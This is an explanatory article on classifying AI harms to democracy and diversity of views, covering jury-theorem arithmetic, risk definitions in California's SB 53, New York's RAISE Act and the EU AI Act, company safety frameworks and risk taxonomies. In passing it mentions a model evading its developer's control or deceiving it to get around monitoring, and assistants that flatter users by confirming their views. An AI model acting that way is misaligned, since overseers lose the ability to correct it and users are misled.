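# Harms from AI to democratic deliberation and epistemic diversity: how to classify and measure them

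## What could be harmed: self-government, deliberation and diversity of views

Harms from AI to democratic deliberation and epistemic diversity are losses in a society's ability to govern itself, debate in public and maintain a range of views. The subject drew wide attention after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text). Much of politics, including campaigning, drafting laws and public argument, depends on language, so a machine that produces language cheaply can affect almost every part of the process. The resulting harms are hard to classify because most schemes for rating dangerous technology count deaths, financial losses and single incidents, and public debate can narrow without causing any of these.

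Democratic self-government is citizens' capacity to form judgments on common problems and act on those judgments through institutions accountable to citizens. Deliberation is the exchange of reasons about a public question among people willing to revise their views. Epistemic diversity is the range of claims, framings and ways of reasoning available in a society or in an AI system's outputs, and how evenly they are represented.

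Self-government, deliberation and diversity of views can each fail alone, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the others. Suppose someone uses AI to flood election offices with bogus challenges to the voter rolls, and officials remove thousands of eligible people. Citizens have lost some self-government, even though their arguments beforehand were as open and varied as ever. Deliberation could fail in a country that keeps honest elections and a full range of opinion if its political camps stop answering one another. Diversity could shrink even where citizens argue in good faith, change their minds and get the government they voted for. If nearly all of them prepared by asking the same few chatbots, a perspective that a religious minority or a trade union would once have raised might never come up.

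Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, propose a mechanism for this last case. Models learn mostly from internet text, so the majority's way of reasoning becomes the default, and minority frameworks rarely shape the output even though they are in the training data. This argument is based on how training works, and measurement would be needed to show whether public debate narrows as a result.

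### Hazard, harm and risk

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into categories so that people can compare them, track them and assign responsibility for them. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues propose a simple taxonomy with three categories. Epistemic impacts affect citizens' ability to make informed choices. Material impacts affect democratic processes, such as elections. Foundational impacts affect the principles underlying democracy, such as accountability and a tolerable balance of power.

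A scheme for classifying these harms needs to distinguish hazards from harms. A hazard is something that can cause harm, a harm is the damage itself, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a chatbot that frames a pension reform the same way for every user is a hazard. It causes a harm if voters then decide without hearing a serious objection they would otherwise have heard. Without this distinction, a single category can mix hazards with harms. The epistemic category used by Summerfield and colleagues includes both political bias in AI systems, which is a hazard, and polarization, which is closer to a harm.

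Most of the harms considered here are diffuse, meaning that they build up from many small events, none of which would count as an incident. No single AI reply about pensions, for example, does much damage. A log that records only reportable events will therefore stay empty even as the harm grows.

### Why diversity matters to collective judgment

Losing a range of views may harm a society, though the society might gain if the lost views are mistaken. The best-known mathematical argument that it is harmful comes from the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem for a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability exceeds one half, and that whether one voter is right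 is independent of whether another is. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the (odd-numbered) group grows, and approaches certainty. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group is likely to be close to each voter's probability of being right, which is above one half.

The theorem depends most on independence, which is a more demanding condition than it looks. A secret ballot stops voters from swaying each other's votes, but it does not remove common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a newspaper they all read. When a common cause misleads one voter, it tends to mislead the rest. In a more realistic version of the theorem, adding voters can raise the majority's accuracy only up to the probability that their shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that those circumstances are neutral. An AI system that millions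 of voters consult is also a common cause.

If 101 voters judge independently and each is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all follow one source that is right 55% of the time, the majority is right no more often than a single voter.

Most electorates sit somewhere between. Let n be the number of voters, p each voter's probability of being right, and r the correlation between any two voters' being right, which is 0 under independence and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The share of correct votes then has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A group of m independent voters would have variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

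m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 101 voters and a correlation r of 0.1, m is 101/11, or about nine. Adding voters barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is ten. *Odds Law* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a committee of a thousand.

Nine independent voters, each with a 0.55 chance of being right, produce a correct majority about 62% of the time, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind for teams of AI models. But a correlated group with nine effective voters may not be equally accurate. The formula matches only the spread of the vote share, and the majority's accuracy also depends on where the correlation comes from. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses an older model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. When the leader and voters are equally competent,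 r is the square of the copying probability, so a correlation of 0.1 means copying about a third of the time.

In the example, that much copying makes the group only about as accurate as its leader, who is right 55% of the time, even though people use their own judgment two thirds of the time. On average, about 69% of the votes are right when the leader is right and about 38% when the leader is wrong, so the majority almost always ends up on the leader's side.

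| How the 101 voters judge | Equivalent independent voters | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 101 | about 84% |
| Correlation 0.1, treated as nine independent voters | about 9 | about 62% |
| Correlation 0.1, from copying one source a third of the time | about 9 | about 55% |
| Everyone follows one source | 1 | 55% |

Karge also gives a limit on copying, below which the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the electorate grows. For voters this weak, the limit is roughly 9%, or a correlation under 0.01.

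Correlations among AI systems can be much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority matched the human majority on 72% of the pairs, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model did as well as the panel. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that differ from the human majority's, and labelling sentences is very different from discussing politics. Still, a citizen who asks a second chatbot for another opinion is probably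 getting a less independent one than it seems.

A shared source that was right 90% of the time would still do better than the independent voters, who as a group are right 84% of the time. The jury theorem therefore supports diversity only when the shared source is less accurate than the group it replaces.

### Hong, Page and the argument for including everyone

In Condorcet's model people only vote, but groups also search for solutions, and Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that differences among members help there too. They simulated agents looking for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, and it jumped ahead whenever one of its steps landed on a higher value. When none did, the next agent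 in the group took over from that point. Over 50 trials, groups of ten randomly chosen agents reached 94.5 on average, while the ten individually best agents reached 92.6. The best agents had similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, at some group sizes, a randomly chosen group beats a group of the best performers if four conditions hold: no agent ever makes a solution worse, no agent always finds the optimum, every solution short of the optimum can be improved by at least one agent, and one agent is uniquely best.

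Ten years later, the mathematician Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once repaired. The repair assumes that no two solutions have equal value. A group containing every agent must then reach the optimum, since someone can always improve, while any number of copies of the best agent do no better than one copy, which sometimes fails. In Thompson's example of a pool of six agents, fifty random picks will almost surely include all six, whereas the best fifty out of 10,000 picks will be fifty clones of the same agent, which is not how anyone hires staff. Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups built for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group, so randomness might explain the random groups' success.

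That last objection has not held up well. Kuehn's reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects most of Thompson's points but finds value in the one about randomization. But Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the diversity reading and argues that the problem is how one measures diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the original result, with the random group ahead in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, and points to diverse groups that regularly beat random ones.

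They also found a more damaging limit. On a fully random landscape the "best" agents are just lucky, because doing well on one landscape does not predict doing well on the next. When Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape, so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill carried over between problems, groups of experts typically won. How the models apply to politics therefore depends on whether people who judged the last pension reform well are likely to judge the next one well. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that these models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability.

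In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) built a defence of democracy on Hong and Page's work. Landemore argues that diversity helps citizens both when they deliberate, which is a kind of problem-solving, and when they then vote, which is a kind of prediction. Voters who judge a candidate on social policy tend to make different mistakes from those who judge the same candidate on economic competence, and the mistakes offset each other. Including more people tends to bring in more ways of thinking, so inclusive decisions should be better as well as fairer.

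The argument from the Hong-Page theorem faces serious objections. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, notes that the theorem requires everyone to rank solutions on the same scale, which political opponents do not do, and that it implies that a random group always reaches the right answer unanimously. Weymark, in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, shows that the theorem's assumptions cannot hold when there are only two options, and assemblies often narrow a question to two options. Landemore (2013) calls the argument purely a priori and says it rests on an ideal type of deliberation.

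Landemore also concedes in her 2012 essay that if citizens share a bias, majority rule amplifies it. She argues that a shared bias is unlikely in a liberal society that encourages dissent and diverse thinking. Heavy reliance on a few similar AI systems could make such dissent and diversity less common.

Condorcet's jury theorem seems to support the case for diversity better than Hong and Page's work does. We can calculate how correlated errors among voters affect a majority's accuracy without assuming cloned problem-solvers or randomly generated problems. But this argument applies only to questions with correct answers, and whether to raise the pension age depends partly on what people owe each other. Some philosophers hold that such questions also have correct answers, but anyone who doubts this will need a different reason to value a range of views.

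### When agreement is a gain

Good deliberation should reduce some disagreements. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, each person judges from a few private sources before deliberating, and people then share those sources as they deliberate. Their views become more alike, and each person has more evidence. Jurors who all come to accept the same forensic report have lost some diversity of views, but that loss is no cause for concern.

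Common ground on values can also be a gain. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which group members privately wrote down their opinions, and language models then drafted statements meant to win the widest endorsement from each group. Participants preferred these drafts to ones by human writers, and the groups moved toward a common position.

People who each take a ready-made answer from the same chatbot also end up with similar views, but they may have replaced several sources with one. The correlation coefficient r rises in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Researchers have to examine more than the agreement itself, for instance whether people can state the best objection to the view they now share. Homogenization, a fall in differences between the texts, ideas or opinions of different people or systems, is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not count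 as a harm without a further finding.

### Rival theories of democracy

The further findings that matter depend on what one thinks democracy is for. For example, a town might be divided over new housing, and an AI system might draft a compromise that 80% of residents endorse.

On a deliberative theory, democratic decisions draw their authority from the exchange of reasons. If residents only submitted opinions and clicked "approve", the town's decision lacks some of that authority, even if the compromise is a good one. On an aggregative theory, democracy combines the preferences people already have, so clicking "approve" is acceptable. The harm would be a draft that distorts those preferences by leaning toward the model's own slant or leaving out a group.

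Agonistic theories treat conflict between organized groups as a permanent and legitimate part of politics. On this view, the worry is that the tenants' association and the homeowners' association will stop meeting, leaving nobody to fight the next bad decision. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related criticism, arguing that much research on AI and democracy assumes away the competition for power. The essay follows the philosopher John Dewey, for whom a public forms when the people affected by a problem recognize it and act together. One of its examples is the US algorithm for allocating donor kidneys, which doctors, patients and donor families fought over for a decade before reaching a compromise that most could accept. By this account, a system that produced the same formula in a week would have skipped the long argument through which they became a public.

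*LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) argues that problems such as hallucination (fluent but false output) and epistemic bubbles undermine democracy's basis in knowledge, especially on theories that go beyond minimalism. Minimalist theories require little more than that leaders compete for votes and leave office when they lose, so a duller public debate hardly counts as a harm under them. Striking eligible voters off the rolls is a harm under all of these theories, but a narrower range of arguments is a harm under only some. Each entry in a taxonomy ought therefore to state which theory makes it a harm.

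### The evidence ladder

Even when it is clear which harm is meant, findings vary widely in how directly they show it. The evidence ladder sorts them into five steps, illustrated here with an invented pension reform.

1. What a system can do: in a test, a chatbot gives the same argument for the reform in 90 of 100 replies.
2. Exposure: usage records show that a fifth of voters asked it about the reform before the vote.
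3. Effects on individuals: in a randomized trial, people who consulted it repeat that argument more often than people who did not.
4. Effects on the population: across the country, letters and public submissions contain fewer distinct arguments than they would have without the chatbot.
5. Consequences for institutions: parliament passes the reform without examining an objection that its hearings would otherwise have raised.

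Any step can be true without the next one being true. Test results may not match what users see. Summerfield and colleagues report that models leaned progressive and libertarian when forced to choose among set answers to political questions, but the same kind of model usually gave balanced replies when answering freely. Exposure to a model's answers may also change nothing, because people ignore what they read or already believed it.

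The gap between individuals and the population is the most likely to mislead, because an effect can have opposite signs at the two levels. If all 101 voters in the earlier example follow the same source, which is right 60% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, and a trial on individuals would show a benefit. But the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 60%. Effects can also cancel out across people, or spread to people who never used the system.

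Institutions may limit the damage from a narrower debate if an opposition party or committee chair still raises the missing objection. A parliament can also overlook an objection for reasons unrelated to AI, so the oversight alone does not show that AI narrowed the debate.

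## Check what existing definitions of catastrophic risk include

A finding on any step of this ladder obliges someone to act only if a law or a company's policy counts the harm as a risk. Whether it does depends on how severe its definition requires the harm to be, whether the harm must come from a single incident or can accumulate, which causes the definition covers, and whether the definition has a category for damage to democracy. Two invented cases help to compare the definitions.

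In the election case, a consultancy secretly uses a language model to run 40,000 fake local residents on social media. Before a national vote, these accounts persuade supporters of one party that voting is pointless, and the other party wins by 20,000 votes. In the narrowing case, people spend ten years drafting their letters, editorials and parliamentary submissions with the same few chatbots, and public debate loses half of its distinct arguments, including some good ones. Nobody planned this and no company broke a rule. Suppose investigators have proved that both happened and that neither would have happened without AI, so the only open question is whether the definitions cover them.

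### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

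- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The harm in the election case does not qualify, because an election result is not property and nobody died, so lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to one would change nothing. SB 53 does count intangible property, but it excludes falls in the value of shares, so a market crash after the vote would not count either. The cause does not qualify either, because people directed the campaign and election offences are not among the listed crimes. If the model had escaped its developer's control and run the campaign alone, the cause would qualify but the harm still would not. Hacking the voter rolls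 comes closest to qualifying, because it is a cyberattack and the rolls are arguably intangible property, but repairing them is unlikely to cost a billion dollars. The narrowing case fails at an earlier step, because it contains no incident.

The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so the definition would not cover a government that lawfully used a frontier model to drown out its critics. A model can trigger a report to the state by deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, but not by deceiving voters. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but the required review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk".

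The death threshold in the definition changed during the legislative process. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave it as 100 deaths, while the committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gave it as 50. The billion-dollar threshold stayed the same. Between the two analyses, legislators narrowed other parts of the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

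New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Neither the election case nor the narrowing case would trigger these deadlines.

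### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without requiring a minimum number of deaths. The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers risks that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread at scale, but they need not come from one incident. The Commission's *Recital 110* page lists negative effects on democratic processes among the possible systemic risks, though the recital only guides interpretation and is not binding.

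Both test cases seem to fit so far, but a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Running fake residents takes fluent text, which older and smaller models also produce. The narrowing of debate might depend even less on advanced capabilities, since it results from millions of people using similar systems. A company could argue that neither risk is specific to the most advanced models, and it might be right.

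The Code of Practice largely settles the election case. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must always assess four specified systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks, analyse each one, and decide which are systemic.

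Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the Code notes that this could undermine democratic processes. The election case fits this description closely, but the narrowing case doesn't because it involved no strategy or target.

The narrowing of public debate could still appear in the companies' own lists of risks. The Code's examples for these lists include democratic processes, freedom of expression and information, and concentration of power. The Code also names features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. The narrowing case has at least two of them, because it grows with a model's reach and is hard to reverse. It lacks another, speed, but the Code treats these features as contributing factors and does not require all of them. A conscientious company could therefore include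 the narrowing of public debate, though a less conscientious one could leave it out by citing the requirement about advanced capabilities.

Even a conscientious company would struggle to see the harm from its own data, because each company assesses its own model, and the range of arguments narrows partly because several companies' models resemble one another. The Code's open-ended list of risk sources includes the number of users and interactions between models, but not similarity between models. Each company might correctly find that its model gives users a reasonable range of arguments, even if all the models give the country much the same range.

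The Code's reporting rules also suit sudden events better than slow ones. A company must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a death within ten, and a breach of fundamental-rights law within fifteen. The election case might count as such a breach. A report must also give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation, and identify the victim or affected group, but in the narrowing case the dates would be arbitrary and the affected group would be everyone.

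The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) objects that the Code's language on democracy is too vague to act on. The organisation wants the Code to give civic discourse and elections their own category and to name concrete threats, such as synthetic phone calls that discourage voting, forged election records and the marginalising of some voices in civic debate. The paper wrongly describes democracy-related risks as appearing only under harmful manipulation, when the Code also lists democratic processes among its examples of other systemic risks. But that list ranges from major accidents to non-human welfare and doesn't describe what damage to a democratic process would look like, so the complaint seems right for anything short of manipulation.

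The same organisation points out that other parts of the AI Act offer little help. The Act's bans on manipulative AI require proof of significant harm and a direct causal link, and the election case meets that requirement only because its evidence is stipulated. The Act's list of high-risk systems covers AI "intended" to influence votes, and a general-purpose chatbot is not intended for that.

### Company frameworks

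The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion, which was one of four tracked categories in the first version, released as a beta in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, which would have ruled out releasing a sufficiently manipulative model.

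The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also lists areas that need more research, but persuasion is on neither list. Severe harm now means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To become a tracked category, a risk must have a plausible causal pathway, be measurable through tests of a model's capabilities, be severe, and be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. Its harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

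The election case meets several of these criteria. The causal pathway is plausible, a small consultancy could not have run 40,000 convincing residents so cheaply in 2021, and the result takes effect at once. Severity is harder to establish. "Economic damage" is broader than property damage, and a change of government in a large country could easily move hundreds of billions of dollars. But the size of the harm would then depend on whose economic policies were worse. If the fraudulent winner managed the economy well, there would be no damage under the framework, even though the voters had lost just as much self-government.

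The narrowing case could meet the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable, since a slow harm qualifies if nobody can undo it. The measurability requirement is harder to meet. A test of one model's capabilities cannot show how similar a society's arguments have become, and there are no deaths to count and probably no credible dollar figure.

In its announcement *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would still address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The consultancy would probably be breaking those restrictions, and OpenAI might catch it. But such rules apply to users after a model is available, while a tracked category can delay the release. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, posted on the forum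 LessWrong, accepts that society has to deal with much of the persuasion problem, but argues that OpenAI should have kept tracking it.

The April 2025 framework was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to place a model in the highest cybersecurity tier. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further. Its plans covered monitoring, security and keeping models responsive to human oversight, but did not mention persuasion.

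Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. The company linked it to its research on how AI manipulates people and how to test for it. The election case would probably count if Google DeepMind treats a national election as a high-stakes setting and a wrongly decided one as severe harm. The narrowing case would not count, because it involves no misuse. Two leading companies made opposite decisions about much the same risk within five months, which suggests that the scientific evidence did not require either decision.

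Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set a threshold close to OpenAI's: large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it considered the capability too poorly understood. Neither version covers either test case, though Anthropic has since revised the policy.

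### Catalogues without a threshold

Documents that only describe risks can be broader. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets no minimum severity. Its second edition, published in February 2026, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The election case belongs under malicious use, which has a section on influence and manipulation. The closest match for the narrowing case is the section on human autonomy, under systemic risks. But that section is mostly about individuals who lose the habit of thinking critically as they rely on AI, and a country's debate can narrow even if every citizen still reasons well.

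The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers have collected from dozens of earlier frameworks. It has seven domains, divided into about two dozen subdomains, and harms to democracy and diversity of views are spread over at least five of them:

- 3.2, pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality;
- 4.1, disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale;
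- 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy;
- 6.1, power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits;
- 6.3, economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

The election case fits easily in 4.1, but the narrowing case is split across three subdomains. People handing their judgment to chatbots belongs in 5.2, the influence this gives a few companies belongs in 6.1, and cultural homogenization appears in 6.3, which is mainly about the value of human work. The narrowing case doesn't fit 3.2, the subdomain that sounds closest, because it involves people's views becoming too similar. Subdomain 3.2 covers personalized misinformation that leaves people in separate bubbles with no shared reality.

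The Repository also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The narrowing case is unintended and arises after deployment, but it has both an AI and a human cause, because the models are similar and people choose to use them. Someone counting entries to see how much attention this harm receives would have to search five subdomains and remove duplicates, and might still miss it.

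| Definition | Threshold and unit | Causes admitted | Election case | Narrowing case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage; one incident | Weapons help, certain unsupervised crimes, evading control | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the EU market; accumulation allowed | Anything specific to the most advanced capabilities | Arguable | Arguable, but weaker |
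| EU Code of Practice | Companies set criteria for each risk; accumulation allowed | Four specified risks, plus others that companies identify | Inside | At each company's discretion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars; accumulation allowed if irremediable | Three tracked capabilities | Outside; usage rules apply | Outside |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, on manipulation | Severe harm, with no figure | Misuse of a manipulative model | Probably inside | Outside |
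| Anthropic, 2023 and 2024 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Direct causation by a model | Outside | Outside |
| International AI Safety Report | None | Misuse, malfunction, systemic effects | Influence and manipulation | Partly, under human autonomy |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | None | Any | Subdomain 4.1 | Split between 5.2, 6.1 and 6.3 |

### Why the thresholds are narrow

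These exclusions have a practical reason. A company has to know before it releases a model whether a rule applies, and a regulator has to be able to show afterwards that someone broke it. Both can check a threshold like "more than 50 deaths", but a rule like "do not narrow public debate" gives an engineer almost no guidance on what to build.

Another reason is that harm from narrowed debate is harder to demonstrate. Testers can examine whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and few people dispute that releasing one is bad. When debate narrows, every causal link from the model to the institution can be disputed, and some of the resulting agreement may be a gain. OpenAI also defends its high bar as a way to give the most severe risks the attention they deserve. A framework that tracked every social effect of AI might well track dangerous pathogens less carefully.

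The most serious objection to broad thresholds is that they could give governments power over speech. Under a law against narrowing public debate, an official would have to decide which arguments are missing, and that official would work for people who want to win the next election. A government could call its opponents' campaign "manipulation", or require chatbots to give its own position more space in the name of diversity. A definition limited to deaths and property damage doesn't grant this power to correct public argument, which is itself a threat to self-government.

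These reasons are much stronger against prohibitions than against duties to measure and disclose, which are most of what SB 53 imposes. As Gluck explains, the law penalizes large developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework. The threshold therefore determines what companies have to investigate and write about, so if it leaves out democratic harm, they don't have to look for it. Disclosure duties can raise the speech problem too. In 2024 a US appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report how many distinct arguments a chatbot offers on pensions would probably be safer than a duty to report whether its answers are extremist, but a court might still object.

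None of this justifies requiring a single incident. Regulators already deal with harm that accumulates. For example, they limit the average concentration of fine particles in the air over a year, and nobody has to identify the car or factory responsible for a particular death. Air pollution is an easier case, because its victims can be estimated statistically and cleaning the air doesn't require anyone to judge opinions. But it shows that regulating slow harms and regulating speech are separate problems, so a legislature that didn't want to judge public debate could still drop the single-incident rule.

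## Add categories for democratic and epistemic harm

A legislature that dropped the single-incident rule would still have to say which slow harms the law covers. Researchers have proposed sorting such harms by the democratic value at stake, the part of government that stops working, or how small damage grows into large damage. The election and narrowing cases help show what each approach adds.

### Sorting by democratic value

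Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, start from five principles: freedom, fraternity, equality, the rule of law and tolerance. They then group the risks that recur in the literature into seven categories, which they call AIRD (AI Risks to Democracy):

1. Subversion of autonomy: systems steer people's choices, often without their knowledge.
2. Unfairness: biased systems treat groups unequally or shut them out of politics.
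3. Power asymmetries: a few companies and governments control data, infrastructure and decisions.
4. Danger of authoritarianism and totalitarianism: governments use AI for surveillance, censorship and coercion.
5. Undermining public discourse: misinformation and polarizing content degrade debate.
6. Undermining democratic principles: participation, representation and accountability weaken within a formally democratic system.
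7. Erosion of trust: people lose confidence in information, in institutions or in their own judgment.

A parallel list of seven contributions, such as efficiency and accessibility, lets an assessor record that the same system also does some good.

These labels show why an entry matters. Mentxaka and colleagues also list responses and responsible actors for each category. For public discourse, for example, they suggest labels showing where content came from, platform audits and fact-checking, to be carried out by platforms, regulators, civil society and electoral authorities. Mentxaka and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework empirically, and parts of it look imprecise. For instance, it lists energy-efficient computing as a remedy for undermining democratic principles.

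The main difficulty is that the values overlap. Almost any harm in the other six categories also undermines democratic principles. Distorted debate is also one cause of lost trust, so a single deepfake (a convincing AI-made fake recording) can belong in both of those categories. The narrowing case fits poorly under public discourse, which is mostly about misinformation and polarization. It fits better under democratic principles, whose diagnostic criteria include weakened pluralism, but that category is the vaguest of the seven.

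*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) instead adapts the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository into democratic exclusion, surveillance, electoral misinformation, malicious interference, loss of civic participation, concentration of power, and systemic fragility. It pairs these categories with an Incident Severity Score. An organisation that already sorts its risks by the Repository's domains could adopt these categories with little effort.

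It would also keep some of the Repository's problems. The election case could go under electoral misinformation, which depends on what people say, or under malicious interference, which depends on who is behind it. The narrowing case still has no obvious place. The participation category comes closest, but it covers echo chambers, extreme content and people delegating civic decisions to machines.

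### Sorting by the stage of government that fails

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues ask where government breaks down. The risks they consider are threats to democratic self-government.

They describe government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens send demands and information to institutions by voting, commenting, petitioning, protesting or suing. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies weigh this input and decide. In the feedback stage, institutions announce and explain their decisions so that people can contest them and take part again. The links between stages matter as much as the stages. An agency might receive every comment on a pension reform and publish a clear decision, but the loop is broken if the comments could not have affected that decision.

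The draft describes seven failure modes:

1. Belief homogenization. Many people draft and think with a few similarly tuned models, so the range of framings and arguments in public debate narrows. Rival newspapers can challenge a slanted front page, but nobody else sees a private chat.
2. Belief reinforcement. Assistants that remember their users and try to please them confirm what each user already thinks, so people become less willing to revise their views.
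3. Congested bureaucracy. Writing a comment or an appeal used to take enough effort to keep the number manageable. AI removes most of that effort, but agencies often have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. They may respond with complicated forms or paid fast tracks, which favour people with more resources.
4. Epistemic flood. Plausible content costs far less to produce than to check, so corrections arrive too late. Even a crude fake takes work to refute. In March 2022, Ukraine's government had to respond quickly to a poor-quality deepfake of President Zelenskyy calling for surrender.
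5. Unauditable authority. Officials and companies make decisions with AI systems whose stated reasons may not be the real ones. There are too many decisions to review, and trade secrecy can keep investigators out. Citizens then cannot contest the government's decisions, and regulators cannot reconstruct a company's.
6. Normative centralization. A government that buys a model also gets the developer's rules about which requests and framings are acceptable. Some choices that belong to elected officials pass to a company, often in another country.
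7. Power concentration. Governments answer to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service. As AI replaces these contributions, citizens lose leverage, much as they do in states that live off oil.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use "belief homogenization" to describe a worry about what people say in public. The name is a little misleading, because they don't expect AI to convert everyone to one ideology. This failure can occur alongside belief reinforcement, since people could make their cases in much the same terms while their underlying beliefs moved apart and hardened. A study of newspaper letters might then correctly find homogenization in the same year that an opinion survey correctly found polarization.

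The draft also sorts the seven failures by their relation to alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood and power concentration are independent of alignment. For example, a perfectly aligned model would still make it easy to send an agency a million comments.

On this account, alignment causes belief homogenization, belief reinforcement and normative centralization. Developers train models toward answers that people rate as helpful and safe, which filters out unusual answers and rewards agreeing with the user. The more closely a model follows its developer's rules, the more effectively it brings the developer's values into a government that buys it.

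Unauditable authority is partly a result of alignment's current limits, because nobody can yet reliably confirm that a model's displayed reasoning is what produced its answer. Better methods would help, but they would not reduce the number of decisions to audit or give auditors access to trade secrets.

This sorting shows who can fix which harm. An AI company can train a model to give more varied answers, though they would be somewhat less consistent, but it cannot hire more staff for an overloaded agency. "Caused" is probably too strong for homogenization, though. If Abiri and Towfigh are right that majority ways of reasoning dominate the training text, models would tend to reproduce them even without alignment training.

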